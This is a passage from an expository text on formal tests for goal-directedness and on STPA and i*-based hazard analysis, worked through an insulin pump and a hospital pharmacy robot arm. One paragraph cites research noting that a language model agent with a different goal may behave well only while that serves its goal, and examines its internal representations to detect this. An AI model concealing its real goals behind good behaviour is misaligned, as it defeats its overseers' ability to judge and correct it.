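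Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this sort of comparison into a general test. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. They describe it as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that the system usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

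Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible goals or rules. In the most general version, a description's weight halves for every extra bit it takes to write down, so simpler descriptions start with more weight. Orseau and his co-authors place the thermostat on the "knife edge" because its goal and its rule are about equally simple. They contrast it with part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This part reacts to each position without searching ahead, but its rule is an enormous list of numbers, while the goal description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

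They tried the test on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the test favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one. The test also favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon instead of the 36 it needed. That balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient path there was strong evidence that the triangle was heading for it. When the triangle turned at each wall, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path better than the goal of avoiding walls did.

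The test's result depends heavily on which descriptions the observer has thought of. In a further trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to another. When every candidate agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the device description predicted this path better. Once Orseau and colleagues included agents that sometimes change their goals, the test overwhelmingly favored the agent description. The test can also favor one description when both predict poorly. After 100 random steps, it gave "device" a 92 percent probability, although neither description had predicted the steps well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to the observer and call it a subjective probability.

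### Rewiring the heater

An observer who can intervene in a system can check an attributed goal more reliably than one who only watches. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change how they choose if their actions affected the world differently. They object that a test like Orseau's is based only on what a system actually does, so a coincidence can make the result wrong. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, as if it had the goal of stopping the water, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would do nothing to block the gap.

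In one of their examples, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, and the goal and the rule then lead to different choices. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, leaves the controller running for a few days so that it can register the change, and then checks it when the room is below 20 degrees. A controller with the goal should now choose "off", because "on" would make the room colder, while one that follows the rule should choose "on".

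The choice "off" has a probability of 0.95 under the goal and 0.05 under the rule. If the machine chooses "off", this one reversed choice favours the goal by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1. If it chooses "on", the evidence favours the rule by the same amount.

| Hypothesis | Probability of ten expected choices | Probability of one reversed choice after rewiring | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
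| Rule: "on below 20, otherwise off" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Goal: keep the room at 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

An intervention can thus distinguish hypotheses that no amount of passive watching can. The observer should still account for her prior beliefs. If the controller looks like an ordinary thermostat, she may have thought the rule 100 times more likely than the goal. After one reversed choice, the rule is still more likely by about 5 to 1, but after two, the goal is more likely by almost 4 to 1. This calculation assumes that the controller's errors are independent, but a loose wire could reverse every choice, so she should restore the original wiring and check that the controller changes back.

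The test must allow the system time to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its way of choosing from those made afterwards, when it can no longer respond. Even a person would fail if someone secretly reversed the heater and tested her a second later. But an ordinary thermostat fails however long the electrician waits, so by this definition it is not an agent.

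Kenton and his co-authors add that the thermostat and its designers together do pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The researchers conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This resembles Yu's claim that machines qualify as agents because they embody their designers' reasons, but it is more exact about where the ability to adapt lies. An insulin pump and its manufacturer can adapt together, since the manufacturer may send out new software within a month of hearing about slipped cannulas. But the wearer would be unwise to rely on that ability overnight, because the pump alone does not have it.

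Interventions can also distinguish a system's goals from its means. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse on ice can step left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter usually puts it on the left instead, a mouse that notices will start stepping left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the opposite side. But if the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means.

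A similar experiment could test whether the insulin pump's goal is insulin in the body or turns of the motor. An engineer could leave the cannula on a table for a week, so that no insulin reaches anyone, and occasionally make the motor stick. If the pump kept correcting for the sticking motor and changed nothing else, the motor's turns would be the better candidate for its goal.

These conclusions depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the system's actual goal, the procedure may identify a means to that goal as the goal itself. Kenton and his co-authors prove that their method gives the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. In one of their examples, a person and a robot share the same goal, and the procedure mistakes them for a single agent.

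### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a matter of degree instead, based on how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. For a system with a known goal, the score is the average, over its choices, of

ln(probability of the choice, given the goal) − ln(1 ÷ number of available choices),

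added up if there are several decisions in a row. Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, the calculation uses whatever level of competence predicts its behaviour best. At each level it assumes that the system behaves as randomly as that level allows, so that the observer does not build in any habits for which she has no evidence.

Their example is another mouse, which can move towards some cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average logarithm of −0.50 and chance has −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system that chooses at random scores zero, as does any system for a goal it can't affect. A lectern can do only one thing, so it would score zero for every goal.

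The heater controller that made ten good choices out of ten scores 0.69 per choice for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. A fixed rule that makes the same choices also scores 0.69, because the score depends only on behaviour under the conditions the observer has measured. Rewiring the heater is not enough to distinguish the two. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system that reliably does the worst possible thing scores as high as one that reliably does the best, so an ordinary thermostat that keeps cooling a cold room after the rewiring would still score 0.69. They mention a variant that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance. With this variant, the thermostat scores −0.69 after the rewiring, while a controller that adapts returns to 0.69. They also suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help distinguish true goals from goals that merely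 fit the behaviour, but leave this for later work.

Success is weaker evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve. MacDermott and his co-authors measured this in a grid where a simulated agent had to reach a target square without being blown over a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to three, the score for perfect play fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many more ways of moving would have reached the target. The same problem arises if an observer credits the heater controller with the goal of keeping the room between 5 and 35 degrees, since almost any pattern of switching would achieve that in a mild climate.

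The score also depends on which variables the observer measures. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so she learns little unless she measures effects beyond those actions. If she doesn't measure the effect the system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. She also has to try out other ways of behaving in the same environment, so a recording of what the system did is not enough.

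MacDermott and his co-authors nevertheless see an advantage over Kenton's method, which requires somebody to label certain variables as the mechanisms that an agent could adapt to. They show that Kenton's method counts the same mouse as an agent in a diagram with those labels but not in an equivalent diagram without them, while their own score is the same for both diagrams.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

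In each of these tests, the observer decides which goals to consider. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) remove that restriction in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and ask which goals and beliefs one could consistently attribute to a system. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. She invents an environment that the system might believe it is in and an event that would count as success there. She may attribute this belief and goal together if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

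She can always find such a pair. If the system's behaviour contains no randomness, she can even find a pair for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. To prove this, the theorist supposes the system believes that it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. The ordinary thermostat would then believe that it must switch on below 20 degrees, whatever happens to the room. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and note that it challenges tests like Orseau's, which try to identify agents by their behaviour. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

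Waiting does not remove the unwanted attributions. McGregor and his co-authors prove that if a belief and goal fit the system now, an updated version will fit after the next input and action, provided that the system has no limits on its memory or reasoning. The updated belief has to assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. Only the first success counts, so the system can ignore the possibility that it has already succeeded, since nothing it did then would make any difference.

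The theorem is a more general form of the triviality objection that Dennett answered with the example of a lectern, and it can be answered in a similar way. The thermostat's strange belief has to list everything the thermostat does, so attributing it is no simpler than stating the thermostat's rule and predicts nothing more. Orseau's preference for short descriptions would give the belief no advantage, and MacDermott's measure avoids it by using effects in the room. McGregor and his co-authors doubt that such a belief would often help explain a real system. But they acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which of the permissible attributions is better, and they suspect that the answer may lie in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute.

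The theorem also reveals an assumption in the rewiring experiment. If the controller keeps heating by the old rule, an observer could insist that it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and still believes that "on" warms the room. That description fits everything it does. The experiment counts against the goal only if the controller could have discovered the change, for example because it keeps reading its thermometer after each action and can revise what it does. Conversely, a controller that reverses its choices might contain a longer rule, "if the room has moved the wrong way five times, swap on and off". The 19 to 1 figure compares the goal only with the short rule, not with this longer one. Someone might reasonably reply that a controller with the longer rule has the goal, since the rule is how it keeps the room at 20 when its surroundings change. Testing how far that ability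 extends would require disturbing the controller in other ways, perhaps by opening a window or moving the thermometer.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is right to the extent that every result above depends on hypotheses and variables that someone chose, but that doesn't make the results arbitrary. Once two observers agree to compare the goal with the short rule, they don't get to choose what the controller does after the rewiring.

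A system can also have a goal that leaves little trace in its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that a system with a different goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the system's internal representations. An engineer can do something similar with a simple controller by reading its program, which would show her both the short rule and the longer one.

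### The pump that settles at 8

Passive observation left two explanations for the insulin pump that settles at 8 millimoles per litre every night. Its goal might be 8, or its goal might be 6 and it overestimates how much insulin it has delivered. An engineer can find out which is right on a test bench by replacing the wearer with a simulated patient and supplying the missing insulin herself.

If the pump aims at 6, the extra insulin will bring the simulated glucose down to 6 and the pump will leave it there. If the pump aims at 8, it will reduce its own doses until the reading returns to 8. In the first case she should look for a fault in how the software counts delivered insulin, and in the second for a wrong target. She may find neither result, for instance if the pump delivers a fixed amount overnight regardless of the sensor reading. She would then have little reason to attribute either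 goal to it.

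## Finding hazards when people and machines are both controllers

Engineers can bench-test a pump only after it has been built, but safety analysts have to look for hazards earlier, while it is still easy to change what the pump, the wearer and the clinic each do. They also have to consider accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, a wearer asks for six units of insulin because she expects dinner soon, and the pump delivers exactly six units. Dinner arrives an hour late, and her glucose falls dangerously low even though the motor, software and cannula all worked.

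Some older methods are poorly suited to accidents like this. Fault tree analysis, for instance, starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it, but here an engineer would find no faulty component. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as failures of control. Safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, and accidents happen when nothing keeps those interactions within safe limits. *SARSSi* (Vilela, Silva and colleagues, 2019) lists four ways in which control can fall short. Nobody may be responsible for enforcing a limit, a controller may give the wrong command, something lower down may carry out a good command badly, or the controller may not receive or understand the feedback it needs. In the late dinner example, the pump had no feedback about whether the wearer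 was eating.

### STPA step by step

Leveson's method for finding hazards is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *Integrating Requirements Modeling and Safety Analysis* (Ribeiro, 2025) describes its four steps, following the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a wearer's death or injury. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses when conditions around the system are bad enough. A hazard should be something the designers can prevent. They can't make a kitchen serve a meal sooner, but they may be able to stop a pump from giving a meal dose to someone who has no meal. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint on the whole system. If the hazard is that the pump lets insulin flow freely, the constraint is that the pump must block free flow. They decide later how to meet each constraint.

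Next they draw the control structure, a diagram showing the commands each controller sends down to what it controls and the feedback it receives. A component can both control and be controlled. The pump's software, for example, takes commands from the wearer and gives commands to the motor.

The analysts then ask whether each command could cause a hazard in any of four ways. The controller may fail to give the command "deliver six units for dinner", so that the wearer eats without insulin. It may give the command when it shouldn't, such as when her glucose is already falling. It may give the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, as happened with the late dinner. Or, if the command takes time to carry out, the controller may stop too soon or carry on too long.

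Any case of these kinds is an unsafe control action. Its description must include the controller, the command, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter because six units may be correct before a large dinner and dangerous without one. Designers should leave out any command that would be unsafe in all circumstances. Reversing an unsafe control action gives a constraint on that controller, such as "the pump must not deliver a meal dose when no meal is coming".

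Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. The slipped cannula involves both, since a correct command fails to get insulin into the body, and the false log entry then leads the software to withhold the next dose.

Constraints can create new hazards, so the analysts may have to repeat the analysis. For the delayed meal, Ribeiro proposes that the pump should suspend or cancel the dose if the wearer does not confirm within a set time that she is eating. This helps only if the pump has not yet delivered the insulin. But if the pump always waits until the food is on the table, some doses will come too late, which is another of the four ways the same command can go wrong.

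### The same boxes for a nurse and a microcontroller

An analyst using STPA draws people and machines with the same parts. The table shows how the analyst might describe an on-call nurse and the microcontroller that runs the pump's software.

| Part of the controller | Nurse | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Restore treatment when a dose fails | Keep glucose near the target without giving too much insulin |
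| Process model | What she believes about the wearer, the cannula and recent doses | Logged doses, latest glucose reading, estimate of active insulin |
| Control algorithm | The clinic's procedure and her own judgement | The dosing program |
| Command | Tell the wearer to change the cannula | Turn the motor |
| Feedback | The display, the wet patch, what the wearer tells her | Turns of the motor, sensor readings |

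Both controllers can make the same mistake. After the cannula slips out, the microcontroller's process model includes four units that the wearer never received. A nurse who sees only the dose report will also believe the wearer received them, and may tell the wearer to wait. In either case, the analyst asks what feedback would have corrected the mistake. Ribeiro describes a process model as the controller's "internal beliefs", so analysts using STPA routinely attribute beliefs to machines and pay special attention to false ones. Unlike an observer who only watches the pump, an analyst can look up what the microcontroller "believes" in the program.

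The standard diagram of a controller has a box for the process model and another for the control algorithm, but none for the controller's goals. The closest thing is the responsibility in the first row, which the analyst assigns as that controller's share of enforcing the constraints. It therefore records what the analyst wants from the nurse, who may have other goals.

The method treats people and machines differently in some respects. Safety engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep causes such as "human error" out of the definition of a loss, so that they don't assign blame before analysing the accident. Leveson also warns against blaming people for mistakes that a better design could have prevented. Analysts can also know less about a person's control algorithm than a machine's. The microcontroller's algorithm is the dosing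 program, but a clinic's written procedure is only evidence of what a nurse will do on a busy night.

Ribeiro's model of the pump divides the patient into a human controller, who programs the pump, and a human body, which receives insulin and returns glucose measurements. This usefully separates what the wearer decides from what happens to her. But Ribeiro also makes the body responsible for responding to insulin as expected. Nobody can instruct or reprogram a body to do this. It is an assumption about the patient, like the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn exactly when it is moving on the runway, and an analyst should record it as one. If it is listed as a responsibility, people may think that somebody is taking care of it.

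### Hazards inside an i* model

An STPA analysis does not record what the people in a system want, and ordinary i* has no symbol for a hazard. Researchers at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and their collaborators have worked to combine the two. Vilela's group published SARSSi*, a six-step method that uses i* unchanged and represents hazards as goals in negative form.

In their example, the user of an insulin pump depends on the infusion mechanism for the goal "Avoid incorrect treatment". Under this comes "Avoid an overdose", and under that "Do not have free flow". Free flow has five possible conditions: broken valves, a difference in air pressure, a pump positioned much higher than the infusion site, a damaged delivery path and a large change in temperature. Any one of them is enough, so the infusion mechanism has to avoid them all. With three conditions, the logic is

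not (A or B or C) = (not A) and (not B) and (not C),

and so the analyst connects the negative goals with an "and" link. Each condition, or the hazard as a whole, then gets tasks that reduce the danger, such as keeping the pump within a certain temperature range.

Any existing i* tool can draw these models, which Vilela and colleagues count as an advantage. But a hazard then looks like any other goal, and only the letter H in front shows that it belongs to the safety analysis. "Avoid an overdose" is labelled a hazard, although the hazard is the overdose itself. The actors in the model include the battery and the alarms. In the method's third step, all the actors become components of the control structure, and the dependencies between them become communication paths.

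iStar4Safety, an extension of i*, gives hazards a symbol of their own. An actor has safety goals, and missing one of them may lead to an accident, whose severity the analyst records. A hazard is a kind of anti-goal, joined to the safety goal by a link labelled "obstructs". The analyst breaks each hazard down into causes until she reaches causes that somebody can act on. To each of these she attaches a safety task, meaning something an actor does to reduce the danger, and any safety resource that the task needs. The ordinary symbols of i* remain available, so the same diagram can show that a safety task makes the pump harder to use.

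RESafety is a process for filling in such a diagram from an STPA analysis. It has changed a good deal over three years. In 2023, Ribeiro, Castro and colleagues used the patient as their example in *Integrating Goal Oriented Requirements Modeling and Safety Analysis with RESafety*. Her safety goal was "Set up basal infusion", which wrong settings can obstruct by causing an overdose or an underdose. A year later, the example was the pump's microcontroller, drawn with the same symbols.

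The 2025 version has six steps: define the scope, draw the iStar4Safety models, draw the control structure, find unsafe control actions, work out loss scenarios and safety requirements, and update the models. The diagram shows constraints and responsibilities as safety goals, unsafe control actions as obstructing the responsibilities, loss scenarios as the causes of those actions, and safety requirements as tasks that deal with the causes. A reader can therefore trace the reason the pump shows recent insulin before accepting a new dose to a wearer who repeats a dose because she can't see the last one, and then to the overdose.

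### The pump's hazards and constraints

*Integrating STPA with Safety Requirements Modeling* (Ribeiro, Castro and Argenton, 2024) works through part of an analysis of a low-cost insulin pump that Brazilian universities and industry were developing together. The main accident, A1, is that "the patient is injured or killed from overexposure or undertreatment". The hazard that can lead to it, H1, is a dose that is wrong in quantity, location or timing. The analysis concentrates on the command that programs the dose, mainly for basal insulin, the slow supply that a pump delivers throughout the day.

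| Cause of H1 | What happens | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| UCA1 | The controller does not send the command for basal insulin | C1: the controller must send the command |
| UCA2 | The controller commands too much basal insulin | C2: the command must be correct |
| HC1 | A broken valve lets insulin flow freely | C3: the valve needs regular checks |

Ribeiro and her co-authors also found unsafe control actions of the other two kinds. In UCA3, the controller commands the basal rates for each hour of the day in the wrong order. In UCA4, it makes an extended bolus, a meal dose spread over time, too short. UCA3 shows why it is useful to ask about timing separately. If the pump swaps the midnight and noon rates, the total for the day is still correct, so a check on the total would miss the error.

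The broken valve differs from the other causes because no controller has given a bad command. In full STPA, it would belong in a loss scenario, as a reason a correct command does not have its intended effect. Ribeiro and colleagues had not yet decided how to include loss scenarios, so they listed the valve separately as a hazard cause.

C1 and C2 only reverse the unsafe control actions, and C2 is too vague for an engineer to test until someone specifies what a correct command is and how the controller could know. Earlier in the same paper, the excessive command comes from the patient and has two more specific constraints: the patient must enter the value her treatment requires, and the pump must allow an upper limit on the dose. In the worked example, UCA2 reads "Commands excessive basal dosage", which omits who or what gives the command.

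Omitting the subject matters because the remedy depends on which controller made the error. If the wearer types the wrong number, a confirmation screen may help. If the microcontroller calculates the wrong number from a faulty glucose reading while she is asleep, the screen is useless. A vocabulary that fits people and machines equally well makes the subject easy to omit, because the sentence sounds complete without it.

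C3 has a similar gap because it does not assign the checks to anyone. A wearer can't see a valve inside the pump, so she needs to know whether the clinic or the manufacturer will check it. The i* side of the method helps here. Under its guidelines, the analyst uses a dependency link to make a particular actor responsible for each safety task. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their models are partial, that they tried only one example and that their involvement may have biased them in favour of the approach.

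Ribeiro's thesis extends the analysis of the pump and shows how easily the links between unsafe control actions and hazards can go wrong. It defines H1 as hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to death or injury, and H2 as hyperglycaemia (high glucose), which it links only to injury. But the table of unsafe control actions links doses that are too small or too late to H1, and doses that are too large or too early to H2. All five entries are the wrong way round. An engineer who followed the links from an overdose would conclude that it could injure the wearer but not kill her. A program could confirm that every unsafe control action is linked to a hazard, but only someone who knows that insulin lowers glucose would notice that these are linked to the wrong one.

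### A robot in a hospital pharmacy

Ribeiro's larger case was a robotic arm intended for the pharmacy of the Hospital das Clínicas in Recife, which supplies medicines for about 250 patients a day. Pharmacy technicians collect the medicines on each patient's list, or "ticket", and put them in a labelled bag. The arm was meant to do the collecting. A camera reads tags on the shelves and packages, a gripper picks up ampoules, a suction device lifts soft packets, and the arm drops each item into the patient's bag. Ribeiro worked on the project for seven months, with access to the robot, its developers and the pharmacy staff. The hospital tested the arm in a pilot but did not install it permanently, for budget and planning reasons.

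Her analysis has three actors: the pharmacy employee, the support team and the robotic arm. It starts from five losses and eight hazards, such as delivering the wrong treatment or coming too close to a person, and assigns the actors 21 responsibilities in total. The first round produced 52 unsafe control actions, 301 loss scenarios and 283 safety requirements. Of the unsafe control actions, nine belong to the employee, 15 to the support team and 28 to the arm and its controller, so an analysis of the arm alone would have missed almost half.

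In these tables, people and machines often make similar mistakes. For example, one unsafe control action is that the arm drops medicine when there is no bag to catch it. In one loss scenario, a faulty sensor signal "causes the system to believe a bag is in place when it is not". In another, the employee makes the same mistake because something distracts her or blocks her view. Under the requirements, the employee must confirm by eye and on the screen that the bag is there before she starts the arm, and the controller must release the medicine only if it has confirmed immediately beforehand that the bag is there. The controller's check also covers cases where somebody removes the bag after the employee's check.

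Seven other dangers did not fit the form of an unsafe control action, so Ribeiro added a category for them called hazardous conditions. In one, a person enters the arm's working area while the arm is moving. The employee is responsible for staying out, but staying out is not a command, so searching the commands in the control structure would not find this danger.

The step from i* to the control structure is less successful. RESafety's rule is that an actor who depends on another becomes the controller, and the actor depended on becomes the controlled process. This works for the pump, since the wearer depends on it for her programmed dose and also gives it commands. In the pharmacy, however, the employee depends on the support team for help when something goes wrong, so the rule would make her the team's controller. Ribeiro instead makes the team the controller and changes the label from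 "Be supported" to "Give support" to match.

Her preliminary model of the hospital contains a more extreme case, although she did not develop it into a control structure. The patient depends on the doctor for treatment, so the rule would make the patient the doctor's controller. But an actor can badly need something from another actor without having any power over that actor, and for safety this is often the most important fact about their relationship. An analyst should therefore base the control structure on who can give commands to whom, and use the dependencies to identify who would be harmed if nobody gave those commands.

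Requirements 21 and 24 are identical (the screen must clearly show at all times whether the arm is ready), so there are fewer than 283 separate safeguards. Ribeiro expects later rounds to remove redundancies. She also acknowledges that the volume of material raises concerns about the analyst's workload and about consistency, and that the diagrams had already become complex after one round.

### Whether the methods find more hazards

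To evaluate RESafety, Ribeiro surveyed specialists in requirements and safety engineering, choosing people she could easily reach. They had postgraduate degrees and at least three years of experience. They watched tutorial videos and then filled in a questionnaire with six items on how useful the process seemed, six on how easy it seemed to use, and an open question. The responses were mostly positive, though the specialists pointed out limitations and suggested improvements. They assessed an earlier version with seven steps, two of which Ribeiro later merged.

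The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists can follow the process when someone explains it, and that they like the idea. It does not show that RESafety finds more hazards, because respondents did not have to find any. To test that, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same unfamiliar design, have one group use STPA alone and the other RESafety, and compare the hazards they find with a list from independent experts.

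The insulin pump would be a poor choice for such a test because its hazards are already well known. Vilela's group drew on published hazard analyses of insulin pumps, and Ribeiro cites earlier work for most of the loss scenarios and requirements in her pump example. These examples show that the diagrams can represent known hazards. Vilela and colleagues also compared SARSSi* with three other ways of specifying safety requirements, but on 20 features, such as whether a method offers guidelines or generates reports, rather than on the hazards each one found.

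The evidence on STPA itself looks better. Ribeiro reports that studies have shown STPA to find all the hazard scenarios that fault tree analysis and HAZOP find, and more. In HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low or absent. Ribeiro's source for the comparison is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, who have an obvious stake in it. She adds that fewer engineers use STPA than the traditional techniques. Any comparison also depends on what the researchers count. A method that divides one danger into six scenarios will seem to find more than a method that describes it once, so comparing which serious hazards each method missed is more informative.

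In 2025, Manjunath and colleagues extended GRL, a language related to i*, with symbols for hazards in work that people and robots do together. Their experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of safety diagrams in Ribeiro's review, and its participants became significantly more accurate and more confident. This supports putting hazards into goal models, at least for readers who have to understand them. But the method did not use STPA, so the result does not show the benefit of combining goal models with STPA.

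### What goals add to a control model

STPA already gives a safety reason for every constraint. The pump has to limit the dose because an excessive command could cause an overdose, which could kill the wearer. Redrawing this chain in i* may make it easier to discuss but doesn't change the reason. But i* also adds reasons unrelated to safety, such as the wearer's wish to spend less time on her diabetes, and these often determine whether people will put up with a constraint.

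The difference is clearest when someone deliberately departs from the plan. In one of Ribeiro's loss scenarios, a wearer programs less insulin than her doctor prescribed because she is afraid of hypoglycaemia. The proposed remedy is for the pump to recommend that she confirm any dose well below the recommended amount. She would probably confirm it, since she entered the dose she intended. Her process model may be accurate, and more feedback about the dose would give her no new information. She is accepting higher glucose to reduce her chance of collapsing in the night. An analyst who recorded that goal would be more likely to consider an alarm that wakes someone when her glucose falls, which might make the full dose acceptable to her.

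The word "goal" adds much less to an analysis of the pump's software than to one of the wearer. When a pump holds glucose at 8 millimoles per litre instead of 6, an engineer needs to know whether its target is wrong or whether it overestimates the insulin it has delivered. STPA puts the target in the control algorithm and the estimate in the process model, and the engineer can inspect both. STPA uses the same model for the wearer, but her control algorithm combines what she wants with how she tries to get it, and the engineer can't inspect her to separate the two.

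Modelling goals also helps when one person's aims put pressure on another. In a loss scenario from the pharmacy, "pressure from operations staff leads to rushed or incomplete safety verification", and the support team authorises the arm while it is unsafe. In another, the team hesitates to stop a malfunctioning arm for fear of disrupting patients' care. Ribeiro addresses the rushed verification with a safety checklist and an explicit confirmation, but a hurried person can complete both without looking. The operations staff are not among the three actors in her model, so it cannot represent what they want or why the support team gives in to them. An i* analyst could add them, with a goal such as getting the day's medicines out on time, and then ask whether the hospital could keep a technician ready to collect medicines by hand whenever the arm is out of use, so that refusing to authorise it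 would cause less disruption.

The arm can also take a shortcut. In one scenario, it picks up a medicine without reading the tag, and one possible cause is "time-saving optimizations". Whoever adjusted the software to save time was in a hurry, or was working for someone who was. An engineer can remove the shortcut in an afternoon, and the arm will then read every tag no matter how long the queue gets. But the next person who has to speed up the arm may well put the shortcut back, unless the model shows why the arm reads the tag and who wanted to save time.

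## When the machine fails or surprises its operator

An insulin pump delivers nothing because moisture has corroded a battery contact and the motor no longer gets enough power to turn. Nobody could have foreseen this by considering the pump's goals and beliefs, because a pump that wants to hold glucose near 6 millimoles per litre and believes that the wearer is at 11 should deliver insulin.

Dennett accepted this limit when he first described the three stances. He wrote that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, which considers a thing's actual condition. His one exception was a machine designed to break down after a certain time, because breaking down is then part of working as designed. He added that intentional predictions are open to "short-circuit falsifications" that nobody could predict from that stance, even in principle.

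This is a serious limitation for safety work, which is largely about departures from what a machine ought to do, but it doesn't rule out intentional description for every fault. The nurse could not have predicted or explained the cannula slipping out by describing what the pump "thought". But once she knew that the pump's record was false, she could work out what the pump would do with it. When a fault gives a machine wrong information, much of the intentional description remains usable. None of it is usable in the case of the corroded contact, because the pump can't act on its information, even if it is accurate.

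Programming mistakes cause a different difficulty. In the pump with the reversed dose limit, every part works and the software has the right information. Someone could keep the intentional description by saying that this pump wants to give everybody at least ten units, but that only restates the faulty instruction. Finding the mistake requires reading the program, which means taking the design stance.

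Dennett also noticed that when an intentional prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that he didn't hear something, didn't know something or had different priorities, and only later question whether he is rational. This order makes sense with people, who often turn out to have had a reason, but it can be dangerous with a pump. A wearer whose pump has gone quiet may suppose that it is holding back because it thinks she still has active insulin, and wait an hour for a dose that the motor can't deliver.

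### Reasons from the top, causes from the bottom

Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) showed how explanations by purpose and by mechanism fit together. Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish national laboratory, analysed what people said while they repaired computers and controlled industrial plants. They moved between several descriptions of the same system, and he arranged these descriptions in five levels that he called an abstraction hierarchy. The table applies his levels to the insulin pump.

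| Level | The insulin pump at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keeping glucose near the target without giving too much insulin |
| Abstract function | Insulin flowing into the body and information about glucose coming back |
| Generalised functions | Measuring, pumping, feedback control |
| Physical functions | An electric motor pushing insulin out of a reservoir |
| Physical form | The size of the reservoir, the material and position of the battery contact |

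Rasmussen's general rule is that reasons for proper function run down from a system's purpose, and causes of malfunction run up from its physical parts. The pump has a battery contact because keeping glucose near the target requires a flow of insulin, the flow requires pumping, and the motor needs current, which the contact supplies. When the contact corrodes, the motor stalls, the pumping stops and the wearer's glucose rises.

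She needs to reason in both directions. Many physical arrangements can serve one purpose. A pump that pushed insulin out with compressed gas would have the same goal as one with a motor, so she can't tell from the goal whether to look for corrosion or a gas leak. But she couldn't tell from the physics alone that the corrosion was a fault, because what counts as a fault depends on the purpose, as with Dennett's vending machine. People who trace faults therefore reason down from the purpose to establish what should be happening, and up from the parts to explain what is happening instead.

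Rasmussen drew a similar hierarchy for human beings, with anatomy at the bottom and values and intentions at the top. He wrote that people at work predict their colleagues from their intentions and motives, and that causal arguments from the bottom up "play literally no role", which he attributed to the complexity and flexibility of the human organism. Citing Dennett's 1971 paper, he added that intentional models were rapidly becoming more important for technical systems too, as those systems grew more complex. Yu later made a similar case for a common vocabulary, but Rasmussen's argument describes what is convenient for colleagues. A nurse in the twentieth hour of a shift may overlook a wet patch because she has not slept, and her intentions do not explain the oversight. Her colleagues can usually ignore her physiology, but anyone who sets the maximum length of a shift has to take it into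 account.

*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* tests Rasmussen's scheme on power plants and finds both methodological and conceptual problems. Two engineers might well put the pump's feedback loop on different levels of the hierarchy. They could still agree that the loop's purpose explains why it is there and that a broken wire explains why it has stopped.

### Two boxes that look alike

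In an i* diagram, a nurse and a program can be two Agents that play the same Role, and STPA models both as controllers with the same parts. This similarity helps an analyst choose between them but misleads her when she asks how they will fail.

Suppose a clinic uses two checkers to catch doses that have had no effect, and each checker misses one in 100. If the checkers are nurses whose mistakes are independent, both will miss about one dose in 10,000. If they are two copies of the same program with the same readings, they will make the same mistakes, and the clinic will still miss one in 100. The diagram shows two actors in both cases. Nurses who trained together tend to miss some of the same doses, so their real figure lies between these two, but they are still less alike than two copies of a program.

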